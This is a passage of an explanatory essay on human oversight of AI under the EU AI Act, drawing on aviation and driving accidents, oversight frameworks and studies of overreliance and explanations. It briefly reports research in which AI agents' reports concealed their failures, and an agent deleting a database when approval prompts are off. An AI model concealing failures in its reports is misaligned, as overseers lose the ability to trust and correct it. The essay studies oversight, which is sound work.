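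The Act has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. Separate checking is an improvement on the shared checking by Skitka's pairs. But national or EU law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

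### Competence, authority and time

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Unlike American rules for reactor operators, it requires neither a minimum amount of practice nor a test.

Overseers can also have less authority in practice than on paper. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may stop making overrides they would find hard to justify. They also describe a personnel manager who has to fill posts with the highest-scoring candidates while checking the scores for unfairness. These two jobs conflict because correcting an unfair score could mean inviting someone who looks less suitable.

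An overseer also needs enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people oversaw an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers, or on borderline marks. This makes sense if they know the AI's weaknesses, but it makes them more likely to miss an unfamiliar error. The workshops were small and explored what overseers want, so they provide little evidence about which strategy catches more errors.

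### Can people do what the law assigns them?

Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, the policy does harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the person who reviews the algorithm's decisions. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show, before adopting it, that people can oversee it.

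Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *Humanwashing* and identify a legal incentive for token oversight. Some rights under the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can remove those rights. Regulators insist that the human contribution be meaningful, but outsiders can seldom see whether it is.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, and improved it when the people were better. Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system could therefore make its decisions worse.

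This supports Green's demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that oversight is useless, because the review compared average performance, whereas the Act aims to reduce harm. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the system on ten harmless findings but catches one haemorrhage it missed has lowered its accuracy and may have saved a life. People also sometimes catch the errors that matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff who screened calls to an American child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when a software fault had made it wrong. They had other information about each family, much as air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert against the radar.

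In a related argument from 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the crash of Air France 447, which many accounts blamed on the pilots, with less attention to the displays and training.

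The Tempe crash fits her argument in part. Prosecutors charged the operator and decided not to charge Uber, despite the company's lax supervision. But the operator had chosen to watch a television show, so she was not merely a scapegoat. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned a third of the blame to the manufacturer, which shows that blame does not always fall on the nearest person alone.

Pilots and controllers could face a worse version of this problem when they work with AI. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describes a double bind. If a pilot crashes after following the AI's advice, a court may ask why the pilot did not recognise that the advice was wrong, and if the pilot crashes after ignoring it, the court may ask why they ignored it. Kirwan, who works at Eurocontrol, suggests testing hypothetical cases with lawyers before such systems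 enter service, because fear of prosecution could lead unions to reject the systems.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think it shows the need for a definition. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 lacked this when they could not turn the trim wheel.
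- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the danger is and which action would reduce it. The Lion Air crews did not know that MCAS existed.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive. The tram driver at Sandilands had probably lost this.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. An operator who prefers a television show to the road does not meet this condition.

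On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This partly answers Elish, because someone who lacked the power, the knowledge or the self-control to prevent a failure was not morally responsible for it, whatever their job title. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not settle legal liability.

Most of Article 14 corresponds to the first three conditions. The requirements that overseers be able to override and stop the system give them causal power, and those on understanding the system and interpreting its output give them knowledge. The Act does little to secure the fourth condition, although fines give companies a motive to comply. An overseer whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed can have all the powers and training the law requires and still want to approve every case.

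The definition is nearly circular, because whenever a reviewer misses an error, one can conclude afterwards that they lacked sufficient knowledge or self-control. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The conditions are therefore a good checklist for investigating a failure, but they can't be used to predict whether a particular arrangement will work.

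### Overseers at several levels

A second answer to Green is to share oversight among more people instead of relying on one person at a screen. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and divide it into three layers. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

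The framework includes a template for recording who does what. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, medical diagnosis, insulin delivery and air traffic control. The hiring example exposed a practical flaw: two people were formally responsible for oversight, and each could leave it to the other.

In the air traffic control example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of conflicts and recommends new routes. The controller compares its advice with the radar and with what pilots usually do, and can accept, change or reject it. Supervisors watch several sectors and can turn off a faulty function. Engineers record intermediate steps, such as the wind estimate behind a predicted path, so they can find out why a prediction was wrong. Many organisations run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using it. Compliance staff can demand evidence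 and suspend a system.

This arrangement is much stronger than a single reviewer, because a controller who notices a strange recommendation can report it to someone who can fix the cause. Several layers also make it harder to blame everything on the controller. But the systemic and compliance layers mostly act after the event, so they cannot help with a conflict that is 40 seconds away.

The example is also too optimistic in places. It describes oversight as almost always feasible in air traffic control, because backup systems allow every aircraft to land if the main ones fail. But on the night of the Überlingen collision, the lone controller could not oversee two workstations properly. A template would have recorded two controllers on duty. A template helps people find gaps in a plan, but someone still has to check whether staff follow the plan. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing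 whether oversight meets legal requirements is an unsolved problem.

### EASA's levels of AI

The AI Act reaches aviation mainly through aviation's own safety rules, in which the Commission must take requirements such as Article 14 into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has published guidance that sorts AI into six levels. Kirwan summarises them roughly as follows:

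| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the work with machine learning | Does the task |
| 1B | Gives advice, like an advanced assistant | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Directs it towards the person's own goal |
| 2B | Starts tasks by itself and negotiates over a shared goal | Shares the work and adjusts who does what |
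| 3A | Runs the operation | Oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation | Cannot intervene |

Kirwan sees the step from 2A to 2B as critical, because no civil cockpit yet has a system that sets its own priorities and negotiates with the crew. But systems at the same level can differ in an important way, as they could on earlier scales. He places a planned assistant for airport control towers at level 2A. It suggests a runway sequence for aircraft and implements it if the controller does not respond within a short time, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. Another 2A system might wait for an instruction, which would make it much safer with a distracted controller.

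In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, with draft guidance on technical assurance, human factors and ethics. Its review of reduced-crew flights shows more clearly what it accepts as evidence. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, with more automation to compensate. EASA commissioned a study, published in 2025, of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The researchers concluded that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. The pilot flying alone might fall asleep or become incapacitated, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and might need help from a colleague who had just woken up.

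This finding is useful because those proposing single-pilot cruising had to match the safety of the existing arrangement, and could have failed. Article 14 does not require high-risk AI systems to match the safety of existing arrangements. The finding does not prove that single-pilot cruising is unsafe, and better cockpits might change the answer.

### 165 requirements and three prototypes

Kirwan's list of 165 human-factors requirements is more detailed than EASA's guidance, which contains 51 of them. Ten of the 165 deal specifically with human oversight, and others cover explanations, abnormal events, the handling of AI errors, training and staffing. Each requirement is a question that a design team has to answer with evidence. Kirwan wrote them for kinds of machine learning narrower than language models. The AI Act does not ban language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan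 believes it does, so the list may need extending sooner than he expected.

He and his colleagues applied the list to three prototypes, usually in a full day with each design team:

- FOCUS helps a single pilot who has been startled, for example by lightning. It uses body sensors to detect the startle and an eye tracker to see where the pilot is looking, then highlights the instrument that matters most.
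- COMBI suggests up to three alternative airports when bad weather closes the planned ones. It takes less than a minute, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for a crew, and the pilots can question its choices.
- ISA is the runway assistant for control towers.

The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues. The designers changed how FOCUS shows whether it is on, and considered whether its highlighting might interfere with other alerts. They also planned to measure workload and look systematically for ways FOCUS could fail. A second round of simulator tests with airline pilots covered some of these issues. Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots to regain control quickly, but gives no figures. The lightning scenario also leaves out the harder case of a false airspeed, like the one on flight 447, which might lead FOCUS to highlight the wrong instrument because it depends on flight data to judge what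 is happening.

The 27 issues show that the list makes designers think, and the teams said they found it useful. This evidence does not show that the resulting system is safer, because no team designed the same system without the list. Designers can also come to treat a long list as paperwork. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX followed accepted guidance and still relied on pilot reactions that nobody had properly tested.

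### Which approach can fail a test?

Aviation's approach is the closest to being testable, because it can end with putting licensed pilots or controllers in a simulator, having the AI fail, and measuring the result. Kirwan recommends letting crews see the AI fail, and suggests months-long simulations to reveal complacency that a single session would miss. The other approaches help define what to measure. The four conditions suggest why an overseer might fail, and the template identifies who should notice a problem and what they should do.

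Article 14 could support a similar test if a standard turned "effectively" into a number. Suppose a standard required reviewers to catch at least 90 percent of a certain type of error. An inspector could plant known errors among their ordinary cases. If the reviewers catch all of them, the number needed for 95 percent confidence follows from:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 29

Reviewers who catch 90 percent of errors on average would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching all 29 planted errors. Demonstrating a 99 percent catch rate in the same way would take 299 planted errors. The calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones, that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the next, and that reviewers don't know which cases are planted.

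A hospital or a bank could plant 29 errors in its normal work over a few weeks. The provider could run the test first with typical users, but the deployer would have to repeat it with its own staff and workload, because a reviewer who passes with five minutes per case may fail with 15 seconds.

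## Which methods carry over to AI, and on what conditions

A test with planted errors shows whether reviewers catch enough of them, but an organisation whose reviewers fail it still needs a remedy. Transport has tried many. Engineers and regulators aimed most of them at one particular weakness, so they are likely to help with AI only where its operators have the same weakness. Five questions help to identify it:

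- Does anything signal the failure?
- Does the operator have time to act?
- Can the operator see the truth independently of the machine?
- Has the operator practised what they now have to do?
- Is there a safe state to fall back to?

| Case | Signal | Time to act | Independent view | Practice | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | An alarm, but no message naming the cause | About a minute | Partial, from instruments that still worked | None at cruising altitude | Level flight, if a pilot held it |
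| Überlingen | A spoken command | 36 seconds | Poor at night | Tupolev crew: none with TCAS in a simulator | None |
| Tempe test car | An alert 0.2 seconds before impact | None after the alert | Yes, through the windscreen | Weeks of training | Braking, which the software held back |
| Level 3 car | A takeover request | Usually ten seconds | Yes, once the driver looks up | Rare | Stopping, in lane if necessary |
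| Driverless taxi | A request, if the car detects the problem | Minutes, once the car has stopped | Only through the car's sensors | Daily | Standing still, which can block a road |
| Approval prompt | The same for harmless and dangerous commands | As long as the user likes | Yes, if the user knows the project | Constant, but mostly in approving | Refusing the command |
| Silent defect in code | None | Until the deadline | Yes, by running a new test | Varies | Not releasing the code |
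| Colonoscopy with AI | None for a growth the AI misses | The length of the examination | Yes, on the same screen | Less unaided work than before | A repeat examination |

The crew of flight 447 had almost no time to respond to an alarm. Methods that give people more time, such as an earlier takeover request, would not help a programmer looking for a silent defect, who may already have hours but gets no alarm. The programmer's position is closer to that of a wartime radar operator watching for submarines.

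Approval prompts look safe in this comparison only while they are on. If a user turns them off, an agent can delete a database in seconds, and the user may have neither time to stop it nor a backup to restore. So the answers depend on how people set up a system as well as what it does.

Some of the questions also matter more than others. If a machine can reach a safe state on its own, it matters much less that its operator is slow or out of practice. If nothing signals a failure, time and skill help only an operator who checks for one.

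### What is different about AI

An autopilot has a limited set of functions, so engineers can list many of the ways it fails. Instructors can also stage a blocked airspeed probe in a simulator because it is a known failure. This kind of preparation is harder for a general-purpose agent, which attempts whatever its user types. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, and that testing many-step behaviour takes far more resources than testing single answers.

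AI systems also change often. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of a system that learns as it goes. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses "freezing" such systems between periodic updates, so that users and regulators know what they are dealing with. In acute medicine, though, a system that kept learning might save patients whom a frozen one would not. Most language models are already frozen, because they do not learn from each conversation. But developers replace them every few months, so a user's experience with one version may be misleading about the next. A company that has measured how well its reviewers catch errors would have to measure again for each new version.

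Agents can also produce plans and commands faster than anyone can read them, and agents that work together produce messages to one another as well. Mitchell and colleagues add that a group of agents can fail because one does not pass on information that another needs.

Plausible but false information is an old problem, as with the 747 pilots who followed a false airspeed. But an airspeed is a single number that pilots can check against other instruments. A language model's answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives this as a reason why overreliance on these models is hard to measure. Endsley adds that the more natural an AI's language, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it.

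Airlines and railways choose, train and re-examine their operators, but almost anyone can use a coding agent. Its users are most like the owner of a partly automated car, who gets only a manual. An employer can require its reviewers to practise, but nobody can require this of someone working alone at home.

Software has some advantages over aircraft. A company can run an agent on a copy of its systems where mistakes do no harm, record every action, undo many of them, and easily plant errors for reviewers to find. An airline can do all this only in a simulator, where the pilots expect trouble.

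### Do aviation's lessons apply at all?

Endsley thinks the methods carry over to AI, because a new way of building automation does not change the people who supervise it. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding and working with the automation. Her "automation conundrum" restates Bainbridge's argument that overseers become less able to take over as automation increases and becomes more reliable. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise bases its advice for AI on her research into situation awareness.

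Sellen and Horvitz, writing in Communications of the ACM, take four lessons from aviation: people monitor poorly, struggle to take over, lose skills and trust machines too much. They suggest considering when an AI should monitor the person instead, as a spell-checker does. They also think designers must set new priorities, because today's AI has more freedom to act than earlier automation and can produce convincing falsehoods.

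Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. However, their evidence that oversight is getting worse comes partly from users' own accounts, so it does not show how much people might still learn.

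Sceptics, including some people who work on AI safety, reply that aviation's practices suit only systems that engineers understand well. Checklists and simulator sessions work if the people who write them know what can go wrong and can simulate it. A company that imports expensive procedures without that knowledge may follow them only for show. Staff then skip steps, nothing bad happens, and skipping becomes normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

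Before Air France flight 447 crashed, crews rarely followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and nobody noticed because their flights ended safely. Users of coding agents may be skipping a safeguard in the same way, since many switch off the approval prompts.

The sceptics' argument is strong against procedures that need a list of known failures, but much weaker against findings about people, such as the vigilance decrement and complacency, which researchers have seen with radar, gauges and self-steering cars. Those findings indicate what to expect from a person reviewing an agent, even when nobody can predict what the agent will do. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that human-factors knowledge is relevant but cannot answer every question by itself, particularly how to match each person's accountability to the control they have.

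### Judging each method

Experiments with AI partly support the use of failure exposure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant tried to persuade participants, who received feedback during the experiment, to accept its answers. An unhelpful assistant prevailed in 56 percent of disagreements in the first trial and 35 percent in the fourth. In the final trial, however, it prevailed in 61 percent, although participants rated it as often wrong. The researchers suggest that participants felt less sure of their own answers in that trial. If so, knowing that an adviser is unreliable may not protect people from bad advice on questions they cannot judge for themselves.

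Attention monitoring is harder to transfer, because eye trackers and heart-rate sensors did not identify the programmers who missed silent defects. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks at people's actions instead. The study planted believable false statements in a chatbot's answers, measured how far they influenced participants' finished work, and recorded each action to find patterns associated with overreliance.

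Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers spend more time as an agent's work becomes more complex. They would also plant errors, which they call canaries, and respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or retraining. A missed canary is better evidence than a wandering gaze because it is an actual failure to catch an error. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to rate staff, who might then try to improve their ratings instead of reviewing well.

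An automatic backstop helps only if it catches things that the system it checks misses. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest. The models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time when told to report all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

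In a separate test of 24 scenarios, a second AI with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding. The cases were artificial, language models did the scoring, and two of the four models date from 2024. The result still suggests giving a second checker a different question from the first. In Skitka's pairs, by contrast, both people watched the same screen with the same aid.

The table compares the nine methods. "None" means that no published study discussed so far tests the method on people supervising current AI.

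| Method | Evidence in transport and related laboratory work | Evidence with AI | Condition for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive automation | Ten minutes of manual monitoring improved later detection | None | People can still do the task by hand and know when it is theirs |
| Failure exposure | Seeing an aid fail made people check more, but not enough | Reliance on a bad assistant fell with feedback but did not disappear | Staged failures resemble real ones |
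| Practice rules | Recent practice predicts pilots' handling; counting landings misses other skills | No test of a rule; studies of lost skill disagree | The rule tests unaided performance as well as counting hours |
| Attention monitoring | Cameras detect long looks away, but not a failure to understand | Gaze and heart rate did not reveal who missed defects | The measure predicts missed errors |
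| Precedence rules | In older Boston data, 13% of pilots' responses met the assumed standard | None | Someone has measured who is right when person and machine disagree |
| Automatic backstops | Estimated risk from passed red signals fell by over 80%, partly thanks to TPWS | A classifier blocked 89% of planted commands; people rejected 13.6% | Designers can define the danger, and the backstop has different blind spots |
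| Takeover with fallback | Takeover times vary widely, so level 3 cars must be able to stop alone | None | The agent can stop without leaving damage |
| Requests for help | About 70 assistants supported 3,000 taxis until a power cut | Users reject 39% of an agent's plans; no test of requests it failed to make | Enough staff for a surge, and checks for missed requests |
| Tested assumptions about people | A European study could not show that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two | Planted commands and defects exposed poor detection | Testers use ordinary staff and workloads, and repeat the test when the model changes |

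Automatic backstops and testing assumptions have the strongest case for use with AI. A backstop does not depend on the reviewer's attention, and a test with planted errors can show, before anyone relies on a review process, that it does not work. Neither method requires a full list of what an agent might do, but a backstop protects only against dangers that its designers have described or its classifier can recognise.

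The missing evidence on adaptive automation would be easy to gather. A software company could randomly assign some programmers to write part of their code unaided each week, then compare how many planted defects each group finds in the agent's work. Takeover needs more thought, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The person taking over also needs an accurate account of what the agent has done. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, so this account should come from the record of actions instead of the agent's summary.

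### Showing the machine's reasoning

Better information might solve some of these problems without another procedure. Flight 447's displays never showed the crew that the airspeeds disagreed, and an airliner's mode labels do not show what the aircraft will do next. The National Academies distinguish two remedies: display transparency, which shows a system's state, plans and uncertainty while it works, and explainability, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation, usually afterwards.

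The evidence for transparent displays is fairly good. The National Academies cite a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues (2022), which found that such displays reduce out-of-the-loop problems. They also describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in which people managed unmanned vehicles with an AI that recommended plans. When the display also showed the AI's reasoning, people correctly accepted its advice 11 percent more often and correctly rejected it 12 percent more often. Showing the AI's uncertainty as well raised correct rejections by another 14 percent, but correct acceptances by only 2 percent.

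In a simulated mission-planning task, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found that people were better at resisting an unreliable AI when they could see the information behind its suggestions. Seeing that information also increased their mental workload. Other studies have produced mixed results on whether transparency raises workload, which matters when an operator is already busy.

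The evidence on explanations by language models is less encouraging. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether an AI's answers were correct, and found that they accepted more answers after seeing the model's reasoning or an explanation. Of the answers people accepted, 42 percent were wrong when they had seen the full reasoning and 44 percent when they had seen a summary. These rates depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so they are useful mainly for comparing conditions. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when participants saw arguments both for and against the answer.

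One reason may be that people judge the conclusion first. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors. Participants who trusted the model more found fewer of these errors.

Not every study points the same way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the American law school admission test, along with an AI's predicted answers:

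| | Prediction only | With the AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct predictions | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Recovered from wrong predictions | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Answered correctly overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60 percent of the questions, so people who saw its explanations did better than the AI. They still failed to correct more than half of its wrong predictions.

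The test questions probably explain part of the difference. Each contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation line by line against the text. Someone reading an explanation of an unfamiliar medical result may have no such independent check. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier work that fits this account. Explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on the wrong ones. But sources help only if people use them. PaperTrail's own display, which linked a model's claims to evidence in research papers, lowered users' trust without changing how much they relied on the answers.

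### When a person makes the result worse

Even a well-informed reviewer can make a good decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread) above people alone, but 0.23 below either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

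They give an example from experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases. This supports a precedence rule based on who is right when the two disagree. The average loss may also be limited to older experiments, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

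Newer evidence makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

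Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the new one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its answers more often will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

Both reviews set a high standard. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight in which people take over when an AI fails, oversight in which they detect its errors, and synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. A human reviewer can therefore reduce harm without achieving synergy.

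Dividing the work may help more than adding a review at the end. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 review, some division of labour was associated with better performance, although the analysis cannot show that it was the cause. A programmer could, for example, write the tests for a program before seeing the agent's code, so that the standard for judging the code does not come from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's.
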